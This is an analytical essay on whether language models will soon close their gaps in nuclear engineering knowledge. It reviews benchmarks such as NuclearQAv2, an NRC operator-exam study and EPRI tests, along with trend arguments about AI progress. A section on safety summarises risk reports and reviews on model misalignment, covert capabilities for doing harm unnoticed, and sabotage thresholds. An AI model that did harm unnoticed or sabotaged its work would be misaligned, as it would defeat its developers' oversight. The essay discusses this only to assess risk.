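# Will language models soon overcome their current gaps in technical knowledge? The case of nuclear energy

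## The claim that today's gaps are temporary

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run it on their own machines.

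Engineers who try language models on a specialised subject often run into gaps, such as a wrong constant, an invented regulation or a calculation for the wrong kind of reactor. A common reply is that these failings are temporary and will be gone from models in a year or two. This reply has proved right about many past failings. It is also vague about what the gap consists of, how to measure it and how good a model has to be before the gap counts as closed.

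Civil nuclear energy, the use of nuclear fission to make electricity and heat, is a useful subject for making the claim specific. Much of the science is in open textbooks, but much of the working detail is in documents that belong to individual plants, and practitioners know some things that nobody has written down.

### Benchmarks and expert baselines

Researchers usually measure what a model knows with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can compare models with each other and with those from previous years. A score of 70% means little on its own, so benchmark developers often give the same questions to human specialists, whose score is the expert baseline. This baseline depends heavily on who the specialists were and how they worked. A reactor physicist answering questions about water chemistry from memory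 will set a low baseline, but would score higher with a library and a few hours to use it.

Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, which is called saturation. The practical maximum may also be below 100%, because some reference answers are wrong or ambiguous (label errors). A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay about whether language models can reason through unfamiliar problems, found an example in a test of trip planning. The question asked for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16 days unless each day of travel counts for two cities. A model that reasonably replied that no such trip is possible would have been marked wrong.

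### Five meanings of "knowing how to use nuclear energy"

The most modest meaning is recalling facts. For example, the water in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, carries heat away from the fuel and slows neutrons down so that they are more likely to cause further fissions. Textbooks have explained this for decades, so the explanation will appear many times in a model's training text.

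Calculating is harder, since the model has to choose the right formula, keep the units consistent and get the arithmetic right. In a simple case, a 1,000-megawatt plant that delivers 90% of what it could at constant full power produces 1,000 megawatts times 8,760 hours times 0.9, or about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Real problems involve many such steps, each relying on earlier results, so an early mistake makes the later results wrong too.

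Another task is answering questions from plant documents. For example, when one of a plant's emergency diesel generators is out for repair, many American plants may keep the reactor running for 72 hours, and some for as long as 14 days. The limit for a particular plant is in its technical specifications, the part of its licence that sets operating limits. A model trained on every public textbook could still be unable to give that limit. Someone has to supply the document with the question, a technique called retrieval, and the model then has to find the right clause and its exceptions.

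A fourth meaning is doing engineering work with software tools. Suppose an engineer wants to know how warm a storage cask for spent fuel gets in summer. She builds a computer model of the air flowing around it, runs the simulation, checks whether the result has settled, and compares it with measured temperatures. If the two disagree, she starts again. This can take days. There is no answer key, and much of the skill is noticing when a plausible result is wrong.

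The most demanding meaning is taking part in running a plant. During a refuelling shutdown, for example, a maintenance crew replacing a cooling-water pump may discover that the spare part does not fit. Somebody then has to rearrange the remaining work, judge what can wait and tell the control room. A model could help with this only if it had up-to-date information about the plant, a defined place in the chain of responsibility, and some of the practitioners' tacit knowledge. The first two requirements have little to do with how capable the model is, and even a better model would still need a regulator's permission.

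### What makes "temporary" testable

A forecast that the gap will close can be checked once the forecaster names a task, a required reliability and a date. "Models will soon understand nuclear plants" has none of these. A usable forecast would be that by December 2028, a frontier model given a plant's technical specifications will correctly answer at least 99% of questions about permitted repair times, as judged by licensed operators.

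The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the reliability required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a given probability. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) gives METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model succeeded 99% of the time on four-minute tasks, 80% on tasks of around three hours and 50% on tasks of around 17 hours. Requiring 99% rather than 50% success therefore shortens its time horizon by a factor of about 250. GPT-4, which is three years older, succeeded 29% of the time on the four-minute tasks. *Current Limitations of LLMs* concludes from this that future models will almost always succeed at tasks that today's models complete half the time. That is a reasonable conclusion for tasks like METR's,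 many of which involve software.

Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model failing at 5% of steps will usually fail at a 15-step task. Its chance of completing the task is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or 46%. If the failure rate per step falls to 1%, that chance rises to 86%, and at 0.1% it reaches 98.5%. A small improvement from 95% to 99% reliability per step can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, which is one reason to take the optimistic reply seriously.

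Checking answers also reduces errors, up to a point. *Current Limitations of LLMs* describes a system with a 10% error rate whose answers go through a second pass of equal accuracy. The second pass catches nine mistakes in ten, which lowers the error rate to about 1% at twice the cost. The calculation assumes that the two passes fail independently, and the author concedes that it does not always work out. In plant work the assumption would often be false, because if a model lacks the current revision of a procedure, a second copy of the same model lacks it too.

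Proving high reliability takes a long test. A model with a true error rate of 1% would answer 300 questions without a mistake about one time in twenty. A benchmark with 50 nuclear questions is therefore too short to show that a model is right 99 times in 100, though it can show a large improvement.

### The trend argument

Few people who call a gap temporary spell out their reasoning. Written in full, it has five premises.

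1. The gap is one of ability, and tests can measure it.
2. Scores on comparable questions have risen at a known rate.
3. That rate will hold for the period in question.
4. Questions about nuclear energy follow the general trend.
5. A higher score means that the gap is gone in use.

A hypothetical model answers 70% of the questions on a nuclear test correctly, and scores on similar tests have been rising by ten percentage points a year. If the first four premises hold, models will score about 90% in two years. The last premise lets us draw a conclusion about engineers and plants from that score.

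The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be 59%. They are not really independent, since continued progress would also give developers more reason to bring models into difficult workplaces. The figure therefore only illustrates that a conclusion can be much less certain than each of its premises.

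How much the argument relies on each premise depends on which of the five meanings is at issue. For recalling facts, a test question is nearly the same as the task, so improving the score nearly amounts to closing the gap. For running a plant, the argument has a problem from the start, because part of the gap is a lack of access and authority, which no test of the model measures. Even where the gap is only one of ability, measurement is becoming more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's review of public models from November, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". If this is true in the field that evaluators watch most closely, measuring ability in nuclear work is unlikely to be easier.

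### Extrapolators and empiricists

The disagreement over particular gaps reflects an older one about what counts as evidence for the future of a fast-changing technology. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an essay by the economist Samuel Hammond, names the two sides. Extrapolators expect a measured trend to continue unless they see a specific reason for it to stop, while empiricists count on an ability only once models have demonstrated it.

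Hammond argues that people keep underestimating AI because they are blind to exponential growth. On a simple extrapolation, the length of task that models can reliably perform has been doubling every five to seven months. Over two years that would multiply it by 11 to 28, so anyone who expects models to be only slightly better by then will be far off. Hammond's favourite example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on the trend line the same day. The two releases showed that the curve was not flattening at that point, though they cannot show that it never will.

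Extrapolators can also point to many tasks that people wrongly predicted language models would never do. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that as late as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". A better example comes from the essay itself, which took seriously the AI researcher François Chollet's view that language models match patterns and cannot reason about new problems. It offered as some of the best evidence a family of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, on which models did badly and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the wording. Within months, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and a note added at the top of the essay says that readers should move significantly towards the opposite view.

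The standard examples of what models cannot do have also been changing. In July 2026 a commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* complained that if failing to be superhuman counts as a limitation, one might as well fault models for being unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof made with Claude.

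This record is good evidence against anyone who is certain of a permanent limit, but much weaker evidence about when a limit will be overcome, which could be in two years or fifteen. People also remember the failed predictions that machines would never do something better than the ones nobody has yet had occasion to revisit. Confident forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

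A careful empiricist can doubt that today's gaps are temporary without claiming that they will never close. On this view, a trend on one set of tasks is only indirect evidence about another set, and the link between them is what is in doubt. One commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* compares benchmark tasks to tiny islands in an ocean of everything people can do. The commenter argues that when a benchmark becomes famous, developers work on it and the score rises, but the score is no longer a sign of general ability. The evidence offered is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that most people find easy. A model reached the 85% target on the first version in December 2024, but the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10% on the third version in July 2026. The essay's author replies that the third version is a different and harder test because it consists of small video games, and that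 models learn whole categories of problem, of which there may be only a few dozen.

This disagreement matters a lot for nuclear energy. If reactor calculations belong to a large category with the rest of physics and engineering, models will get better at them as they improve in that category, even if no developer ever thinks about reactors. If they are a separate skill, someone will have to work on them specifically. The most informative evidence would be scores from several generations of models on nuclear questions that no developer had reason to prepare for.

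The argument over the general trend has meanwhile grown sharper. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) treats these figures as confirmation of what had been obvious for months. If so, extending the old trend would underestimate future progress. *Mother Jones* gives several reasons for doubt. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI, using a similar measure, found that its own progress had sped up only slightly. Recent gains also came with enormous increases in money and computing power that may not continue. The measurements come mostly from simulated tests, and the effects on real applications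 are harder to see.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who once dismissed language models as toys and has since said this was a mistake, takes a position between the two camps. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) argues for very wide margins of error. Within three to five years, models might outdo human experts at most economically useful thinking, or they might only become cheaper and somewhat better, and neither outcome would be surprising. Carlini argues that no known law limits language models the way physics stops anyone from reaching the moon by building taller towers, a comparison favoured by people who believe in a hard limit. But Carlini also cites the American space programme as a reason not to assume that rapid progress will continue. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, and an intelligent observer in the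 1960s could easily have predicted bases on the moon, but the funding then declined.

In March 2025, Carlini named signs to watch for. One sign of continued growth would be models that help to produce their successors, and METR's findings suggest that this has happened. One sign of a plateau would be funding that dries up within a year or two, which has not happened. The evidence since then favours continued growth, but it concerns models in general and does not show whether general ability carries over to a specialised workplace. Carlini also worries that models may make mistakes so rarely that companies put them in charge of important decisions, until one mistake is catastrophic. A high score would make companies more likely to trust a model with such decisions.

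### Why the question matters for safety

A model's limits are also a reason to think it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that the company's models might act on aims their developers never intended, a problem known as misalignment. Its argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists the possibility of capabilities changing suddenly with scale as one of the limitations.

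METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight, so it is not conclusive. A judgement that rests on inability holds only until more capable models replace the ones reviewed. Anyone who says that the gaps in technical knowledge will be gone in two years should therefore expect safety arguments based on gaps in ability to last about as long.

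Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities is meant to deal with this by setting thresholds in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a threshold brings commitments into force. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, for instance, the company is to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Another threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and in November 2026 people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the category of risk from automated research. Mowshowitz objected to that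 decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or only expected, so the two decisions are largely compatible. In effect, Anthropic had judged its present model by observation and its own position by extrapolation. It had a practical reason to look ahead. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, the company's prospectus warns investors that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company can develop matching safety measures.

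People who accept the same trend line, and the same uncertainty about it, can sensibly plan for different ends of Carlini's range. A safety team has reason to plan for the fast end, because it may start its precautions too late if it waits for proof of an ability. A plant manager deciding whether to rely on a model for maintenance planning in 2028 has reason to plan for the slow end, because the worse mistake there is to count on an ability that has not arrived.

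## Tests of language models on nuclear engineering

Applying the trend argument to nuclear engineering requires a current score and the rate at which scores have been rising. Since 2023, several research groups have published tests of language models in this field. The tests show fairly well what particular models knew at a particular time, but it is much harder to work out a rate of progress from them because nearly every test has its own questions, scoring method and choice of models.

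### The first scores

*Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest of these tests, 100 questions written from scratch by specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The specialists chose not to generate questions automatically, partly because they doubted that questions a model could produce would truly test similar models. Three quarters of the questions can be answered in a few words, such as how many neutrons are in an atom of uranium-238, and the rest need a longer answer.

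A specialist graded each answer on a five-level scale from correct to nonsensical. Grading by hand is slow, but automatic scoring makes simple mistakes. A program that compares letters would give half marks to "H" as the symbol for helium, which is "He". Automatic scoring might also treat 7.99 as nearly right for the atomic number of oxygen, although atomic numbers are always whole numbers.

Llama 2 got 27 of the 100 questions fully right, Galactica 16, Flan-T5 13 and UnifiedQA 5. Flan-T5 nevertheless had the highest average grade, because half of its answers were wrong but on the right topic, while about a third of Llama 2's were nonsense. Some of Llama 2's answers were invented online conversations that included the usernames of real people on Twitter.

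All four models were small, even for 2023. The largest was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Acharya and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which had been out for about half a year. Treating 27% as the frontier score for 2023 would therefore overstate how much frontier models have improved since.

### A larger test from a textbook

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, June 2026) presented a much bigger test from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Despite its name, the test comes from a different laboratory than the original NuclearQA and uses a different scoring method. All 1,239 questions are based on one university textbook, *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*. There are 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 that require a number and 283 that require a word or short phrase.

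The numeric questions are exercises from the book. Specialists supplied some of the true-or-false questions. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, wrote the rest and all of the short-phrase questions from passages of the text, and the researchers removed incomplete or ambiguous ones by hand. A numeric answer counts as correct if it is within 15% of the reference answer. For short-phrase questions, another language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. The table below shows each model's average scores over three runs, as percentages.

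| Model | True or false | Numeric | Short phrase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Nova Pro | 57.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
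| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

Llama 2's 27% from 2023 and the 79% from 2026 cannot be compared directly, because they come from different tests. Someone who guessed at random on the true-or-false questions in NuclearQAv2 and left the others blank would score about 30%, which is more than Llama 2 scored on the older test.

Some of the low scores probably reflect formatting more than knowledge of nuclear engineering. Mistral 7B scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the true-or-false questions, which is unlikely to result from lack of knowledge alone. The test's instructions require the answer inside specific mathematical markup, and a model that wrote a full sentence instead would probably have lost the point.

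The four best models score within one percentage point of each other, a difference too small to be meaningful because the sampling error on a test of this length is a little over two points either way. The researchers report smaller error margins, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the variation due to which questions are in the test. GPT-4o is clearly behind the leaders. It came out in May 2024 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so OpenAI's models gained 6.5 points in 22 months.

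The numeric questions show even less movement. GPT-4o scored 67.0% and GPT-5.2, a model from 19 months later, scored 66.5%.

### Slow progress or a low ceiling

These scores could mean that models are learning nuclear engineering slowly. It is a small subject, developers have little commercial reason to work on it, and much of what engineers know is not in public text. Yuchi and colleagues lean towards a similar view, pointing out that the gap between scores on factual and numeric questions persists in larger models. They suggest that specialised training or outside tools may be necessary. However, gpt-oss-120B, which has the best overall score, has almost no such gap.

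Alternatively, the test may have a practical maximum not far above 80%, in which case it is close to saturation. A ceiling would explain why the leading models' scores are so close together, but this is weak evidence on its own, since models trained on similar text may also share the same gaps.

GPT-5.2 scored 80% on the true-or-false questions and 82% on the short-phrase questions, where guessing hardly helps. A model could score 80% on the true-or-false questions by answering 60% of them reliably and guessing the rest, since about half of the guesses would be right. But a model that can supply the right word or phrase 82% of the time ought to classify more than 60% of the true and false statements from the same book correctly without guessing. Perhaps those statements are unusually subtle, or the judge of the short phrases was lenient, but label errors would produce the same pattern.

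Llama 3 70B's results also raise doubts about the machine-written questions. The model wrote all of the short-phrase questions using the textbook passages, but when it later answered them without the passages, its answers matched its own answer key only 67.5% of the time. It surely missed some because it didn't know the answers, since newer models did much better. It may have missed others because they make sense only alongside the passage they came from, a problem the manual check was meant to prevent. The researchers list the use of an older model to write questions as a limitation.

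Even an example that the researchers chose to illustrate the test is incomplete. It asks how many kilograms of natural uranium are needed to produce enriched fuel containing one kilogram of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and the amount needed depends on how much of that the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question does not specify. For fuel enriched to 3%, a plant whose waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 needs about 199 kilograms, which fits the expected answer. If the waste contains 0.35%, the plant needs about 245 kilograms, so a model that assumed this figure and calculated correctly would be marked wrong because its answer is outside the 15% margin.

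The scoring of the other answers has weaknesses too. The judge is instructed to accept a phrase only if it shares some wording with the reference answer, so a perfect synonym might fail. The printed code uses GPT-J-6B as the judge, a 2021 model far weaker than most of those it would grade. For numeric questions, the printed settings cut off the model's output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.4 would become 12, which is still within the margin, but 0.25 would become 0. The researchers do not say whether the actual runs used these settings. If they did, every model would have failed the questions with small decimal answers.

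The numeric questions also required the models to give a number without any reasoning. This severely restricts a model on a multi-step exercise, unless it can work through the problem in hidden text before it answers. Many recent models can do this, but users can often turn it off, and Yuchi and colleagues do not state whether it was on for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It may have been off, because gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI designed to reason before answering, beat GPT-5.4 by seven points on these questions and GPT-5.2 by almost 13, although it is smaller and older than either. If GPT-5.2 did have to answer immediately, as GPT-4o always does, then their equal scores compare how well the two models do long calculations without working through the steps, and an engineer would have no reason to use a model that way.

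These scores are compatible with either slow or very fast progress, depending on the highest score a perfect model could get. The 6.5-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 removed 23% of the errors if a perfect model could score 100%, but two thirds of the avoidable errors if it could score only 82%.

A specialist could settle much of this in a few days by reviewing the questions that all four leading models got wrong. If the models mostly gave the same answer and the specialist agreed with it, the answer key would be wrong. If they gave various wrong answers, they do not know the material. Until someone does this review, a ceiling on scores seems the better explanation for most of the flatness, particularly on the numeric questions, since it would be odd if a year and a half of development had not made models any better at textbook exercises. The case is weaker for factual recall, where newer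 models did improve and some real ignorance probably remains.

### The reactor operators' examination

Questions that a regulator wrote for people avoid some of these difficulties. Until 2021, candidates for a licence to operate a power reactor in the US took the Generic Fundamentals Examination of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each exam had 50 four-choice questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components, and the pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave a language model all 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021. Half were for pressurised water reactors and half for boiling water reactors, the other common type. The NRC had deleted three questions, which left 697.

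They chose Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google small enough to run on a single workstation. Without help, it answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. Random guessing would give 25%.

The researchers then tried two ways of improving the model. Retrieval from seven volumes of introductory handbooks by the US Department of Energy raised its score to between 62% and 65%, depending on how they divided the handbooks into passages, but the model still failed every paper. Fine-tuning on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question bank, each with an explanation of the correct answer by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, raised the score to 75.6%, and the model passed four papers. With both fine-tuning and retrieval, it scored 79.8% and passed eight.

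The model scored slightly lower, at 75.5% to 77.5%, when the researchers also gave it retrieved passages during training. They trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points between the fine-tuned versions could be due to chance.

When a model passes eight papers out of 14, the difference between the papers it passes and those it fails is mostly luck, not better knowledge of some years' material. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or about eight papers in 14. To pass 99% of papers, it would need to answer about 90% of questions correctly. An improvement of only ten percentage points per question could therefore take a model from passing about half the time to passing almost always. Small gains in reliability matter so much in long tasks for the same reason.

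But luck probably does not explain the best version's low score on the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors. It scored 68%, 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored only four points below its own average. A user would have had no warning of this weakness, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to training questions that covered some of the paper's content poorly.

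Although the pass mark was the same, comparing the model with human candidates is not straightforward. For each exam, the NRC took 40 questions from its public bank, adapted five and wrote five new ones. A candidate who had memorised the entire bank would have been sure of 40 correct answers, exactly the pass mark. Hwang and colleagues removed from the training material every question whose wording matched one on the exams, so in this respect the exams were harder for their model than for a diligent human. Some near-duplicates remained, but when the researchers excluded the 93 exam questions that might have had a near-duplicate in the training material, the score stayed at 79.8% and the number of passes rose to nine.

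The starting score of 51.9% is more puzzling. The original model answered 71% of the questions with diagrams correctly, but only 47% of the text-only questions. After fine-tuning and with retrieval, it scored 68% on questions with diagrams and 83% on text-only ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the diagrams may not be the cause. Still, it is strange for a model to do so much worse on plain text, and something in the set-up may have lowered its score. If so, part of the 28-point gain came from fixing that problem, and the model knew more nuclear engineering at the outset than 51.9% suggests.

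The study does not include a frontier model. Hwang and colleagues explain that they wanted a model a utility could run itself, because power companies are often not allowed to send plant information to an outside company's servers. This choice suits their purpose, but it leaves open how well the best available models would do. A frontier model would very likely beat the unadapted Gemma, but its score would need careful checking because the NRC's questions have been public for years and the model could have seen them in training.

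A model that reliably passed the examination would still have shown only part of the knowledge an operator needs. The examination does not cover technical specifications, emergency procedures or site-specific rules. Candidates also had to pass an operating test and a written examination about their own plant.

### What multiple choice hides

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organisation for the power industry, has tested frontier models on a wider range of subjects. According to EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), 94 specialists wrote and reviewed questions in 35 areas. The American Public Power Association reports a total of more than 2,100 questions, drawn from public sources including EPRI's own reports. The published summaries do not give the share of questions about nuclear plants, so the results do not measure performance on nuclear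 engineering separately.

EPRI had models answer multiple-choice questions, first from memory and then with web search. In the third phase, the models wrote their own short answers, still with web search. The leading models scored 83% to 86% on the multiple-choice questions from memory, and web search added only 2 to 4 points. When they had to write their own answers, their accuracy fell by about 27 points on average. On the open questions that EPRI rated as expert-level, the top models scored between 46% and 71%.

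*Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports a lower top score of 63%, by GPT-5, on the hardest open questions. It puts the other models between 46% and 59%. The two sources give the same lowest score but different top scores, perhaps because they group the questions or the runs differently.

The fall in scores from multiple choice to open questions is the most useful result for interpreting the other tests. If each question had four options, a model that could answer about 81% of them and guessed the rest would score 86%, so lucky guesses would explain only five points of the 27-point fall. The rest must have other causes. Seeing the right answer in a list can help a model recall it, some wrong options are easy to rule out, and an open answer has more ways to be incomplete. EPRI (2026) adds that only a subset of the questions became open ones, so the selection may have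 made some difference too.

If scores on reactor questions fall similarly when the answer options are removed, the fine-tuned Gemma's 80% on the operators' examination would be closer to 50 or 55%. This estimate is very rough because it applies a result from large general models to a small specialised one. But it suggests that a four-choice licensing exam overstates how well a model would answer an engineer's questions, which come without answer options.

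The drop from multiple-choice to open questions also varied a lot between models. Slides for EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) show scores weighted by difficulty, with an expert-level question counting three times as much as an easy one. With web search, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 88% on multiple choice. On the open questions, GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 64%, Claude 63% and Grok 52%. Open questions can therefore still separate models well after multiple-choice scores on the same subject have saturated.

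None of these tests measures whether a model can answer from a plant's own documents. NuclearBench, a newer benchmark, grew out of a project aimed at that kind of use. *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (Nuclear News, September 2025) reported that Atomic Canyon, a company that develops AI for the nuclear industry, and Idaho National Laboratory would build a set of tests for both language models and retrieval systems in nuclear applications. They planned the tests because plants had no standard way to compare products. A first round of results can show which product is best at the time, but a second round is needed to show a trend.

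### The growth rate

Measuring how fast models improve requires putting the same questions to successive models under the same conditions. Among the tests devoted to nuclear engineering, NuclearQAv2 comes closest to doing this. Scores on it rose 6.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, or about 3.5 points a year. This is the only rate of improvement that the nuclear tests provide for a developer's leading models, and it is a weak estimate because it rests on one company's models at two dates. If the test has a ceiling, the true rate is higher. The test also included no models from Anthropic or Google.

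EPRI's multiple-choice scores cover more models over a shorter period. GPT-4.1 scored 80%, o3 83% and GPT-5 86%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other in April 2025, and they differ mainly in design, because o3 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-5 followed in August. The change in design therefore raised the score by three points, as much as the next four months of progress did, and a trend line through the three scores would mix the two effects.

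On the operators' examination, researchers raised one model's score from 52% to 80% by adapting it. Because all the versions share the same starting point, the rise does not measure how quickly models improve from one generation to the next. It still matters for forecasts, because a plant that wants a better model can adapt an existing one instead of waiting for the next generation. A forecast based only on the scores of general models will miss whatever the plant could gain this way.

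The 2023 scores do not help either, because none of the four models appears in the later tests. Someone could rerun the original 100 questions on current models, with specialists grading the answers as before. The result would still be imprecise, because a score of 70% on 100 questions has a sampling error of about nine points either way. The questions have also been on a public website for three years, so current models may have been trained on them.

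The rate at which language models are improving on nuclear questions is therefore very uncertain. The evidence shows that frontier models have improved on textbook knowledge, but not whether their progress in nuclear engineering lags years behind the general trend or keeps pace with it. To extrapolate, a forecaster has to take a rate from other subjects and assume that nuclear engineering follows it, which is the fourth premise of the trend argument.

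Better data may come from EPRI, which built its test to be repeatable. EPRI updates its public page, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, as it evaluates new models, and the page allows comparisons by topic. If one of those topics covers only nuclear plants, the page could eventually provide the missing series of scores, as long as the questions stay the same and developers do not train on them.

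The progress of open-weight models can be measured now. Companies eventually withdraw their old commercial models, but anyone can still download and run Llama 2 or Llama 3. A laboratory with a few hundred unpublished, open-ended questions, checked by specialists, could test every important open-weight model since 2023 within weeks. It would learn how fast these models have improved on nuclear engineering, and whether they have improved more slowly there than in physics or chemistry.

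## How fast scores on expert-level questions have risen

Data on rates of progress are much better outside nuclear engineering. Since 2020, researchers have built several large tests from questions that specialists find hard, and developers have run many generations of models on them. Scores have risen rapidly, but it is less clear how much of that rise would carry over to a subject like reactor engineering.

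### The score histories

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional level. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the test's developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted a harder test because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems.

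| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Expert baseline | Models passed the baseline | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | about 90% | December 2023 | above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | about 70% | September 2024 | 94.1% (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.3% | about 90% | not by August 2026 | 59.0% (June 2026) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 43.8% | 22.1% | before launch | 43.8% (April 2025) |
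| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | none | no baseline | 98% (September 2026) |

Humanity's Last Exam has the most detailed recent record of scores. *Acing this new AI exam* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had the best score when the exam launched, 8.3%, and that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4% in February 2026. An earlier version of Deep Think had scored 41.0% in December 2025, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% in June, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in *System Card* (Hacker News). The best score rose by about three percentage points a month for 17 months, with no obvious slowdown.

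These figures are less comparable than they look. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that other leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, and many leave out models that use tools such as web search.

Scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, show how much these choices matter. Published scores for the pair include 53%, 55.5%, 59.0% and 64.5%. The lowest comes from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, which reports that Fable refused to answer 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering when Fable's safeguards blocked a question. The 64.5% in AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* was achieved with tools. This 11.5-point range equals almost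 four months of progress at the average rate, so comparing an early score without tools to a later score with them will overestimate the trend.

Refusals are a particular problem for technical subjects. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 on a range of benchmarks, the safeguards redirected about 8% of the tasks to the older model, and most of these were scientific questions. The safeguards target cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. A test of nuclear energy knowledge could run into similar restrictions, and a low score would then partly reflect the developer's policy.

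### From launch to expert level

Models took 39 months to pass the expert baseline on MMLU and 10 months on GPQA Diamond. They had already passed the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test when it was published. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best independent score was only 55.5% after 19 months.

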